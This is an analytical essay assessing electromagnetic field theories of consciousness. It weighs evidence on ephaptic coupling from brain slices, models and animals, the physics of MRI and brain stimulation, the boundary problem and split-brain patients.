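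In 1955 Roger Sperry, Nancy Miner and Ronald Myers made many cuts in the visual cortex of cats and inserted tantalum wires, which conduct electricity. Sperry and Miner also inserted plates of mica, which does not. The cats could still distinguish visual patterns that differed only slightly. This result is hard to reconcile with Köhler's theory. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that seeing a pattern depends on waves spreading along the fibers that run sideways through the cortex, because the cuts severed many of those fibers.

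Lashley was not already committed to explaining the brain by its wiring. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, he speculated that a surgeon could rotate the cortex 180 degrees and reconnect its fibers at random with very little effect on behavior. But someone who expects the brain to function despite that much damage should also expect it to function despite some gold foil, whether or not currents matter to perception.

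Köhler did not accept the verdict and returned to the subject in 1965. In 1981, Stadler still called both sets of experiments extraordinarily controversial. One physical objection is that gold is poor at short-circuiting tissue. Currents in tissue consist of moving ions, which cannot enter the metal. They collect at its surface until the voltage they create stops the current. A rough calculation suggests this takes only a few milliseconds for a smooth strip a few millimeters long. After that, the strip acts more like an insulator than a wire, especially for the steady currents in Köhler's theory.

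A thin wire also disturbs only its immediate surroundings. If a long wire of radius a lies across a uniform field E, the change it causes at distance r from its center is at most

E × a²/r²

whether the wire conducts perfectly or not at all. A wire with a radius of 0.1 millimeters changes the field by 4 percent at a distance of 0.5 millimeters. Wide strips and plates have a longer reach, but most of the field in the visual cortex could have survived these operations.

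Hunt and MacIver, who favor field theories, object that the brain's fields permeate the whole tissue, so metal at the surface could not remove them. This objection is fair for the foil, but not for the pins, wires and plates inside the cortex, which must have distorted the field near them.

The experiments therefore count against theories in which perception depends on the exact shape of the field over a millimeter or less. This is a bigger problem for Pockett's theory than for McFadden's, but she could reply that the animals used nerve signals to tell the shapes apart, whatever they experienced. The experiments provide little evidence against the weaker claim that the field slightly influences neurons.

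### How large the push is

The word "ephaptic" dates from the 1940s, when Angelique Arvanitaki showed that activity in one giant nerve fiber could affect another lying against it, with a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds. Field theories of consciousness need an effect on neurons farther away. John Jefferys described this effect, according to *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*. When a large population of neurons is active in synchrony, its field can change the excitability of neurons that are not close neighbors, if they point in a suitable direction.

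A field's effect on a neuron depends on the cell's orientation, because the field acts through differences in voltage along the cell. In a field of 2 volts per meter, the voltage outside the cell changes by 2 millivolts over a millimeter. If a pyramidal cell's long branch points along the field, a little current enters the cell at one end and leaves at the other. This brings the membrane closer to firing at one end and further from it at the other. A cell lying across the field is much less affected.

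For a steady field, the shift at the cell body is roughly proportional to the field's strength. Marom Bikson and colleagues measured about 0.12 millivolts per volt per meter in slices of rat hippocampus in 2004, and 0.2 is a reasonable round figure for a large pyramidal cell that lies along the field. During slow waves, when the brain's field is strong, it can reach about 2 volts per meter, which gives

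2 V/m × 0.2 mV per V/m = 0.4 mV

A resting neuron might be at −65 millivolts and fire at about −50. The field changes the neuron's voltage by less than 3 percent of that 15-millivolt difference, so it can't make a resting neuron fire.

The brain's electric field can shift the timing of an active neuron's spikes. Suppose synaptic input is raising a neuron's voltage by 0.3 millivolts per millisecond. If the field adds 0.4 millivolts, the neuron reaches threshold 1.3 milliseconds earlier, which is 19 degrees of a 40 Hz cycle. If the voltage is rising by only 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, the spike comes 4 milliseconds earlier, or 58 degrees. When the field reverses, it delays spikes instead. Over many cycles, spikes therefore tend to gather at one phase of the field, even if the neuron fires no more often.

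The push can also noticeably change how many neurons in a large population fire, even when it is too small to matter to most of them. Suppose the voltages of 10,000 neurons follow a bell curve with an average 6 millivolts below threshold and a standard deviation of 3 millivolts. About 230 of them would be above threshold at a given moment. Raising every voltage by 0.4 millivolts increases this to about 310, and lowering every voltage by the same amount reduces it to about 165. This is only a rough picture, because real neurons reset after they fire.

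Fast fields have less effect, because a membrane takes time to charge. If it behaves like a simple circuit with a time constant τ, a field of frequency f produces only

1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

of the shift that a steady field would. With τ equal to 10 milliseconds, a field at 1 Hz has almost its full effect, but one at 40 Hz has only 37 percent. The shift of 0.4 millivolts becomes 0.15. Real neurons have branches that respond faster than this formula implies, but the general trend is a difficulty for theories that give the gamma band a special role. Gamma rhythms also tend to produce weaker fields than slow waves do.

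Hunt and MacIver report a calculation that ephaptic effects can travel up to 5,000 times faster than synaptic ones. The field reaches a distant neuron almost at once, but the neuron's membrane still takes milliseconds to respond, and by then the field may have changed.

### Slices of brain tissue

The clearest evidence comes from thin slices of brain kept alive in a dish, where researchers can control the field and block other influences. In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick studied slices of ferret cortex that produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. Applied fields as weak as 0.5 volts per meter changed the timing of the waves. By the estimate above, such a field shifts a membrane by only 0.1 millivolts.

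Fröhlich and McCormick also imitated the feedback that a whole brain would provide. They recorded a slice's activity, calculated the field that similar activity would produce in a living animal, and applied it to the slice in real time. This made the slow waves more regular, and a field of the opposite sign made them less regular. The experiment is valuable because the applied field depended on the tissue's activity, as the brain's own field does, although it came from electrodes outside the slice.

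In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues recorded from single pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex and used a nearby electrode to create a weak, fluctuating field. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* reports that the field changed the voltage across the membranes by less than 0.5 millivolts, close to the calculated 0.4. Yet when the neurons were already firing, their spikes synchronized with the field, especially when it fluctuated more slowly than 8 Hz. The field mainly affected when they fired, not how often. Hunt and MacIver give a field strength of 6 volts per meter for this work, three times the value in the calculation, so the brain's usual field may have a smaller effect.

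In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues tested whether an electric field could carry activity from one piece of tissue to another. Slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus moved at about 0.1 meters per second, and blocking synapses did not stop them. When the researchers cut a slice in two, the waves still crossed the cut if the edges were close together. Hunt and MacIver give 400 micrometers as the widest gap the waves crossed. Applying a local field could slow or block the waves, as expected if they depended on a field.

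Chemical diffusion can't easily explain this. A potassium ion would typically need about 40 seconds to diffuse across 400 micrometers of fluid, while a wave moving at 0.1 meters per second would cross in 4 milliseconds. Hunt and MacIver call the experiment unambiguous proof of ephaptic transmission. Chiang and colleagues say only that the mechanism is "consistent with ephaptic coupling", which seems about right. The effect's range was less than half a millimeter.

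*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021) reports that slow waves in one piece of cortex influenced the rhythm of a neighboring piece with no synaptic connection to it, but only if their layers were aligned. Currents that flow along parallel cells should produce this dependence on direction, whereas a chemical spreading through the fluid should have the same effect however the layers line up.

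Brain slices provide limited evidence about thinking brains. Their slow waves resemble those of deep sleep, when people are often unconscious, and they lack most of the synaptic input that neurons receive in an awake animal. That strong and varied input could make a push of 0.4 millivolts unimportant, or it could make the push matter more by keeping many neurons close to their firing threshold.

### Computer models

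Most simulations of the brain can't show whether its electric field influences its neurons, because they leave that influence out. Shifman and Lewis (2018), in *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics*, explain that modelers usually simulate the neurons first and calculate the field afterwards, because the fluid outside neurons conducts fairly well, which keeps voltage differences small. Where the fluid conducts less well, the field may have more influence, and a model has to calculate the neurons and the field together.

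*Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, published in February 2026, describes a very detailed model of neurons that includes the space inside the cells, their membranes and the space outside. In one simulation, two pyramidal neurons had no synapses or other direct connections, but the places where their spikes start were 1 micrometer apart. Strong input made one neuron fire, and its spikes changed the timing of spikes in the other, which received weaker input.

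This is an interaction between close neighbors, the kind Arvanitaki studied, rather than the effect of a whole population. The result suggests that ephaptic coupling could help nearby cells synchronize. But the arrangement favored a strong effect, and a model can't show how often real neurons are this close together at the right place.

### Living animals

The clearest case in a living animal is the goldfish's Mauthner cells, a pair of large neurons that trigger its escape from danger. According to *Neuron matters*, a single impulse in a Mauthner cell makes 40 to 80 nearby neurons fire almost simultaneously, and studies of this cell gave the first clear evidence of electrical interaction through the space outside cells. The tissue around the cell conducts electricity unusually poorly, which strengthens the local field. The case therefore proves that a nervous system can evolve to use such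 fields, but not that the human cortex does.

In 2023 Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller, whose theory of brain waves also relies on fields, looked for ephaptic coupling in monkeys. The monkeys saw a target, briefly remembered its position and then looked toward it. Pinotsis and Miller estimated the electric field from recordings of two frontal areas, then applied Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past provides. They concluded that the field influenced the neurons and helped to join the two areas in a memory network. Hunt and MacIver cite this as direct evidence that fields help to organize memory.

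The test is weaker than that description suggests, because a field can predict a neuron's activity without influencing it. Suppose the activity of each of 101 neurons is the sum of a shared input and its own independent noise, and the input and the noise have equal variance. Any two neurons then have a correlation of 0.5, but each neuron has a correlation of 0.70 with the average of the other 100, because averaging removes most of the noise. The estimated field is also a kind of average, so it could predict a neuron's activity better than individual neurons do even if it had no influence. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the field.

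*Layers of the monkey visual cortex are selectively modulated during electrical stimulation* (2025) applied an electric field and measured its strength at different depths in two monkeys.

| Layers of visual cortex | Monkey 1 (volts per meter) | Monkey 2 (volts per meter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.53 | 2.76 |
| 4AB | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| 4C | 0.62 | 1.59 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.37 | 1.42 |

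The field was strongest in layers 2 and 3, but the stimulation had no detectable effect on the local field potential there, although it did affect other layers. The researchers infer that the properties of the cells matter more than the strength of the applied field. The strength of the brain's own field is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that the field influences neurons.

Koch (*Book review*, 2024) mentions the possibility that the brain's field affects when neurons spike more than whether they spike. The work in slices supports this well, but researchers still need to show that the brain's own field, at its normal strength, changes what an awake animal does.

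### Scanners, magnets and scalp currents

People can think normally in an MRI scanner, even though the main magnet of a typical hospital scanner, at 3 tesla, is trillions of times stronger than the brain's magnetic field at the scalp. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, because a steady magnetic field produces no electric field in still tissue. It acts only on moving charges, and ions in the brain move slowly. In an electric field of 2 volts per meter, a sodium ion drifts at about a ten-millionth of a meter per second. The magnet's force on that ion is about the same as that of an electric field of 0.3 millionths of a volt per meter, which is nearly 7 million times weaker than the field moving the ion.

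A scanner also has coils whose rapidly changing magnetic fields induce electric fields. In a circular region of radius r, the induced field at the edge is r/2 times the rate at which the magnetic field changes. With a radius of 8 centimeters and a change of 25 tesla per second, it is 1 volt per meter, half as strong as the brain's field in the earlier calculation. But if the field alternates at about 1,000 Hz, the membrane doesn't have time to charge fully, and the formula for fast fields gives a voltage shift of about 0.003 millivolts. Faster or larger changes can stimulate nerves in the body, so manufacturers limit them.

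Scanners therefore don't refute the claim that the brain's field influences neurons. But they are a problem for anyone who identifies experience with the total electromagnetic field, because a scanner changes that field enormously. Such a theorist has to exclude the magnet's contribution, as McFadden's definition already does, for instance by saying that only electric fields count, or only fields that carry information and influence neurons.

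| Source | Electric field in the brain | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's main magnet | None if the head is still | No detectable effect on thought |
| Scanner's switching coils | Around 1 volt per meter, reversing very fast | Too fast for membranes to follow |
| Current through the scalp | Usually less than 1 volt per meter | Can shift the timing of spikes |
| Magnetic pulse from a coil on the head | Around 100 volts per meter, for a fraction of a millisecond | Makes neurons fire |

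A brief pulse of transcranial magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex can make a person see a flash, and one over the motor cortex can make a thumb twitch. This shows that a strong field can change experience, but it does so by making neurons fire, so a functionalist would also expect these effects.

A pulse just too weak to produce a flash still induces a field dozens of times stronger than the brain's own, yet the person sees nothing. If a strong electric field in the visual cortex were enough for visual experience, the person should see something. Field theorists can answer that the pulse has the wrong shape, is too short or carries no information. These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory depend more on the field's organization than on the field itself.

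Transcranial alternating current stimulation sends a weak rhythmic current through the scalp. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling* finds that the resulting fields in the human brain are about as strong as the brain's own. In 2019 Matthew Krause, Christopher Pack and colleagues applied such currents to awake monkeys and found that individual neurons fired in step with them, mostly without firing more often. In 2022 the same laboratory showed that weak stimulation often made neurons' timing less regular when they were already following a brain rhythm. These results are the best evidence from awake primates on whether weak fields can affect spikes, and they match results from brain slices.

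Studies of people are harder to interpret because currents applied to the scalp also stimulate nerves in the skin and cells in the retina. In 2019 Boateng Asamoah and colleagues found that numbing the skin reduced the effect of stimulation on people's tremor. Hunt and MacIver write that fields of 0.4 to 0.8 volts per meter can alter behavior and cognition, and they treat this as independent support for ephaptic coupling, but such effects don't prove that the field acted on the cortex.

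If the applied fields are as strong as the brain's own, it is also unclear why people notice so little. A field of 0.5 volts per meter adds 1 millivolt to the voltage difference across 2 millimeters of cortex, which is at least as large as many of the local field potentials that Pockett identifies with sensations. Yet people usually report some tingling or flickering, not a wholesale change in what they see and hear. Pockett could reply that a uniform field changes the voltages but not where currents enter and leave the tissue, so the essential pattern remains. She would then be identifying experience with the arrangement of these sources and sinks, which is very close to identifying it with the activity of neurons.

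### Separating the field from the firing

Sanfey counts the experiments in brain slices as indirect support for McFadden's theory. They do support one of its premises, that the brain's electric field influences neurons. But that influence would make the field one more mechanism in the brain, like a synapse or a hormone. It wouldn't show that the field is conscious, just as a hormone's effect on how neurons fire doesn't show that the hormone is conscious.

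The deeper difficulty is that the membrane currents at each moment determine the field, so any change in experience that comes with a change in the field also comes with a change in the currents. Applying a field from outside doesn't avoid this, because it changes the neurons' currents too. Even a perfect correlation between the field and experience would therefore fit the view that experience depends only on neurons.

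An experiment could at least test whether the brain's own field influences perception. Researchers could record the field in the visual cortex of monkeys trained to report a faint grating. On some trials they would apply a current that partly cancels the field as it arises, on others one that strengthens it, and on others one recorded during a different trial. The replayed current would have similar strength and rhythm but no relation to what the brain was doing. If canceling the field made the monkeys miss more gratings, strengthening it made them miss fewer, and the replay had no effect, then the brain's own field almost certainly helps them detect the gratings.

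To find out whether experience is tied to the brain's electric field or to the firing of its neurons, researchers would have to change each while holding the other constant. Pockett's proposed clamp would cancel the field while a patient listens for a click, but this would also change the firing, because the field affects neurons. A more complete version would inject a tiny current into each neuron to replace or cancel the field's effect, and would also have to cancel the fields these currents produce.

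| Condition | Field | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Click only | Normal | Normal |
| Field canceled | Absent | Altered |
| Field canceled, push replaced inside each neuron | Absent | Normal |
| Field left alone, push canceled inside each neuron | Nearly normal | Altered |

Nobody can do this at present, because a cubic millimeter of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons and the device would have to control the voltage of each one to within a fraction of a millivolt. In the last condition, the altered firing would also change the field a little, and the device would have to correct for that too.

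Suppose it worked, and the altered firing made the patient miss the click. If she heard the click whenever the firing was normal, with or without the field, her reports would depend on the firing. If she heard it only when the field was present, even though the neurons in the patch fired identically without the field, something other than their spikes would be carrying information to the rest of her brain. That result would be very strong evidence for a field theory, but the field's short range makes it unlikely.

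Most neuroscientists would expect the first result, and McFadden should probably expect it too. But he could still say that when the device canceled the field and replaced its effect on the patient's neurons, she was like Joe in Chalmers's argument, sincerely reporting an experience she did not have.

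## Does a field unify information in a way that circuits cannot?

McFadden needs a reason to connect experience with the field and not with the neurons if he is to say that such a patient felt nothing. His main reason is unity. He claims that the brain's field combines information from many neurons at a single moment, in a single physical thing, and that circuits can't do this because they only pass information from one part to the next.

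### Adding signals and relating them

Where the fields of two neurons overlap, they add, and each contributes the same amount whatever the other is doing. Relating two signals takes more than addition. A system that recognizes things that are both red and round has to respond to the combination differently from the sum of its responses to red and to round. A simple test is to subtract the results for each signal alone from the result for both together, and if nothing is left, the signals have only been added.

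In McFadden's field version of an AND gate, suppose again that each of the two transmitters adds 1 to the field strength at the receiver, and that the receiver responds to any strength above 1.5.

| Quantity | A alone | B alone | Both | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field strength | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Receiver's output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Field energy | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Heat in a resistor carrying both currents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

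The field strength fails the test because the receiver's threshold turns the sum into an AND gate, and in the brain the receiver is a neuron's membrane, which is part of the circuit. The field's energy passes because it is proportional to the square of the strength, but the heat in an ordinary resistor passes for the same reason. Adding many signals at one place isn't special to fields either, since a neuron's cell body adds currents from thousands of synapses.

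McFadden also says that a magnet's field computes. Iron filings around the magnet settle at once into a pattern that a computer would need a long calculation to find. However, a metal plate heated at its edges also settles into a pattern, where the temperature at each point is the average of the temperatures around it. The voltage in uniform tissue without current sources follows the same rule. If the magnet runs what McFadden calls an "algorithm in space", so does the plate, and few people would say that the plate unifies information.

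### What one point contains

At any instant, the electromagnetic field at a point in the brain is described by six numbers, three for the electric field and three for the magnetic field. If each were accurate to one part in a million, that would be about 120 bits, whereas McFadden writes that trillions of bits are present at each point. Many different arrangements of neural activity would also produce the same six numbers. The whole field contains far more information, but it is spread over many places, as it is in a circuit.

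McFadden's comparison with Wi-Fi hides this. A phone can receive a film anywhere in the house, but its antenna has only one voltage at any instant, so the phone must collect the signal over time. In one older version of Wi-Fi, the signal carries at most 216 bits every 4 microseconds, so a one-megabyte picture takes at least 0.15 seconds. This is integration in time, the only kind McFadden says circuits can do. The router has also put the whole picture into one signal before sending it, whereas the brain has billions of separate sources.

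A better comparison is another of McFadden's examples, a portrait of Robert Downey Jr. made with magnets. The magnetic field holds the picture even without iron filings, but as McFadden notes, each part of the picture is in its own place. Nobody could work out what the eyes look like by measuring the field at the chin. The brain's field is more like the portrait because of its frequency, although McFadden thinks it is more like Wi-Fi.

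The brain's electromagnetic field follows the brain's currents almost instantly and stays attached to them, strong near its sources and weak elsewhere, because its wavelength is far longer than the brain. A wave's length in empty space is the speed of light divided by its frequency, and a field behaves like a free wave only at distances well beyond about a sixth of its wavelength. Wi-Fi, at 2.4 billion cycles per second, has a wavelength of about 12 centimeters, so its waves detach from the router within a few centimeters and travel through the house. At 40 Hz, the wavelength is 7,500 kilometers, and a sixth of that is about 1,200 kilometers. A 40 Hz wave is shorter in brain tissue, which conducts electricity, but it is still roughly 900 meters long, so the phase delay across a 15-centimeter brain is only about 0.06 degrees.

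### The photon's point of view

McFadden argues that the field's information is unified in another sense. He says that photons experience neither space nor time between leaving one electron and reaching another, and that consciousness is what integrated information feels like from their frame of reference. The idea comes from the slowing of moving clocks. A clock moving at speed v runs at √(1 − v²/c²) times its normal rate, where c is the speed of light. It runs at 14 percent of its normal rate at 99 percent of the speed of light, and the formula gives zero at the speed of light.

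But in special relativity, light moves at speed c in every frame of reference, so it has no frame in which it is at rest. The zero here therefore doesn't describe how time passes for a photon. McFadden appeals to Einstein's thought experiment about chasing a beam of light, but Einstein concluded from it that the light could never appear to stand still.

In relativity, the interval between the emission and absorption of light in empty space is indeed zero. The interval combines time and distance as (cΔt)² − (Δx)², where Δt is the time between two events and Δx the distance. However, a zero interval doesn't put the events in the same place. If light travels freely from the middle of the brain to two neurons, one 5 centimeters to the left and the other 5 centimeters to the right, the interval from the emission to each arrival is zero, but the two arrivals are 10 centimeters apart and no signal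 has passed between them. A sunbeam also has a zero interval between its ends, but people don't generally consider sunbeams conscious.

The contrast between one field and many particles of matter isn't as sharp as McFadden suggests. Barrett explains that modern physics has one field for each type of fundamental particle. The electrons in a chip or a neuron are ripples in a single electron field, so if sharing a field were enough to unify information, circuits would have unified information too.

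McFadden's answer is that matter waves are very short. An electron with an energy of one electronvolt has a wavelength of 1.23 nanometers, so its information can spread over a molecule but not between molecules. Photons have no mass, and he says their waves extend to infinity. He confuses wavelength with range. Photons also have finite wavelengths, about 500 nanometers for green light. Because photons have no mass, electric forces have no maximum range, but they still fade with distance.

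### One field, many minds

If sharing a field unified information, it would unify the information in every brain, because the whole universe has one electromagnetic field. A field theorist therefore has to explain why each head has a separate mind, which is known as the boundary problem. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!*, credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed account of it, in 1998. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had asked in 1951 why unified self-consciousness appears at the level of the body rather than the cell or the state. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy searched a database in 2023 and found 92 papers on consciousness and the binding problem, but only three relevant ones on the boundary problem.

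They want a theory to explain why experience seems to have a sharp edge, and why a person's mind belongs to neither a small part of the brain nor a larger group, such as a choir. The theory should also explain why people can't enter one another's experience, and how one moment of a bounded experience leads to the next. They accept that some people may deny that the edge is sharp.

Field theorists usually appeal to distance to explain why different people have separate minds, but a field that fades gradually has no sharp edge. A boundary based on distance would also fall in the wrong place. When two people touch heads, the nearest parts of their brains are only about 3 centimeters apart, while one person's left and right auditory areas are over 10 centimeters apart. The two skulls weaken the field between the heads, but if that explains the separation, people have separate minds partly because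 of bone.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report that McFadden has compared the conducting fluid around the brain to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps out electric fields. The head does block most of a power line's field, but it doesn't keep the brain's own field in, or EEG would be impossible. They add that if someone could safely remove this barrier between two brains, we should expect a single merged mind on McFadden's account. His later requirement that a conscious field be complex enough can rule out a toaster but not this merged mind, because the combined field of two brains is presumably at least as complex as either one.

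### Pockets in the field

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for the boundary in the field's topology, meaning the features that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a loop is closed. They suggest that closed field lines in the brain can enclose a pocket. While the pocket lasts, the field inside exchanges no energy with the outside in the same range of frequencies. In the example theory they build on this idea, every such pocket has a first-person perspective. A person's ordinary experience might correspond to pockets several centimeters wide that each last a few milliseconds. Each would include the output of short-term memory, which would make successive pockets feel like one continuing mind. Billions of other pockets could exist in or around a person, but they would vanish almost immediately, without any sense of lasting.

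A loop is either closed or not, so this proposal would give experience a sharp boundary without an arbitrary threshold. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also value it because observers in relative motion agree about topology, although they can disagree about which events are simultaneous. That disagreement would be a problem for a theory that required exact synchrony, but it is tiny. If two events 10 centimeters apart are simultaneous in the brain's reference frame, they are about a billionth of a billionth of a second apart for someone walking past at 1 meter per second, while a gamma cycle lasts 25 milliseconds.

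In a 2022 email exchange with the writer Scott Alexander, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson responded to the familiar objection that the brain produces strong delta waves during unconscious sleep. He thinks brain waves are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, because they also have to form a pocket. He says an AI that used brain waves might therefore still not be conscious.

The brain's field probably can't form such pockets. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite knotted beams of light and light trapped by reflection, but these are free waves in structures not much smaller than a wavelength. A 40 Hz wave in tissue is hundreds of meters long, so it can't be trapped this way in a region a few centimeters wide.

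The brain's slow electric field is also almost entirely the slope of a voltage. The lines of such a field run from higher to lower voltage, so they cannot form closed loops. The brain's changing magnetic field adds a part whose lines can close, but a rough estimate puts that part below a billionth of a volt per meter, compared with about one volt per meter for the rest.

Magnetic field lines form closed loops, but they also do so around the currents in toasters and chips. The loops are nested, and none of them marks a boundary. Because fields add, a closed line doesn't stop another field from passing through. Surfaces of equal voltage have a similar problem. They surround a peak in the brain's voltage as contour lines surround a hill. One could choose the last surface around a peak before it merges with the surface around another. That choice wouldn't be arbitrary, but nothing physical stops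 there.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present their idea as a concept to test. They propose to model the brain's field in detail, search it for closed structures, or pockets, and disrupt these with electromagnetic pulses. If a pocket bounds consciousness, disrupting it should make consciousness disappear briefly, instead of just changing what the person experiences. But the pulses could also make neurons fire, so researchers would need to compare them with pulses that affect the neurons equally but leave the pocket intact.

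### Slicing a computer

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also object that the view that computation is enough for consciousness may not settle how many minds there are. They describe a computer made of water pipes, in which a stream stands for 1 and no stream for 0. Suppose its program produces an experience. Someone then slides a thin sheet lengthwise through every pipe and gate, so that half of the water flows on each side. There are now two complete computers running the same program with no extra water, and pulling out the sheet turns them back into one. Campero and colleagues trace the problem to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describe a version in which someone gradually inserts an insulator along all the wires of a computer until there are two computers running the same program. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson acknowledge that defenders of the view could accept these odd consequences.

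A functionalist has to say how many experiences there are. If every running copy has its own, the sheet doubles the number of minds, and ten rounds of halving would produce 1,024. If identical computations share one experience, a single mind could occupy two machines miles apart. It would become two minds as soon as the machines' computations differed slightly. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think a field theory could avoid this multiplication, because each part of a divided field would have less energy and perhaps less experience.

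Functionalists can accept that the sheet creates a second mind, because it changes the system's causal organization, which is what matters to them. Before the sheet goes in, a disturbance on one side of a pipe spreads to the other. Afterward it doesn't, and one computer can break down while the other keeps running. But Campero and colleagues ask whether the separation is needed at all, since the two halves were already carrying out the same steps. A leaky sheet would be harder still, because there might be no definite point at which one mind became two. Bostrom accepts that there can be fractional numbers of experiences.

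Functionalists therefore have a boundary problem too, but the same puzzle arises for fields. A field of 2 volts per meter is also the sum of two fields of 1 volt per meter with the same shape, and dividing it this way doesn't require a sheet. A field theorist can reply that only the total field is real, but a functionalist can say the same about the water in an undivided pipe.

### Split-brain patients

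Surgeons have carried out a partial version of this experiment on people. To treat severe epilepsy, they sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibers between the two hemispheres. In the classic test, a picture appears on the left side of the patient's view, so the information goes to the right hemisphere. The patient says she saw nothing, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. But her left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out the matching object.

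After the corpus callosum is cut, the two hemispheres still sit side by side in one head, with overlapping fields. If the field unified their information, cutting these fibers should make little difference. Westerhausen (2022), in *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, writes that information from the senses arrives separately in the two hemispheres and that the fibers of the corpus callosum unify it.

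*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small part of the back of the corpus callosum intact. On tasks that usually reveal a disconnection between the hemispheres, BT performed about as well as people who had never had the operation.

| | Fibers in the corpus callosum | Hemispheres' fields overlap? | Combines information across hemispheres in tests? |
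|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | All | Yes | Yes |
| BT | A small part | Yes | Yes |
| Patients after a complete cut | None | Yes | Often not |

McFadden replies that fields fade too quickly to join the hemispheres by themselves, and that the operation breaks the chains of synchronized neurons that normally relay conscious information between them. This explains the patients' behavior, but it means that even a healthy brain would need nerve fibers to unite what the left hemisphere sees with what the right hemisphere sees. Yet McFadden's case for fields began with the claim that a wire can't join an experience of green to an experience of roundness.

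He could say that the fibers only deliver the signals and a field then combines them locally. But neurons at the receiving end can also combine signals through their synapses. To show that the field is needed, he would have to find a combination that the synapses can't produce.

It is also unclear whether the operation divides consciousness. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, contrast laboratory tests that suggest a divided consciousness with everyday life, in which patients seem to be one person. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, conclude that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified. That conclusion would fit McFadden's more recent view that the single field keeps the patient's consciousness whole. But if a patient has a unified consciousness and still can't tell whether two pictures on opposite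 sides match, her unified consciousness doesn't integrate that information, which is what the field was supposed to do.

Surviving nerve connections could explain the unity that remains. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient who could still match shapes across the two sides of the visual field about four decades after a complete cut. Some of the patient's brain networks, including a visual one, still spanned both hemispheres, probably through pathways below the cortex.

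The brain's anatomy suggests a way to test whether the field contributes. The areas that respond to touch on the feet face each other across a narrow gap between the hemispheres, while the areas for the hands are far apart on the outer surfaces. If fields carry information over short distances, patients with a complete cut should compare touches on their two feet better than touches on their two hands. Researchers would have to rule out surviving nerve pathways, including any that carry touch from a foot to the hemisphere on the same side.
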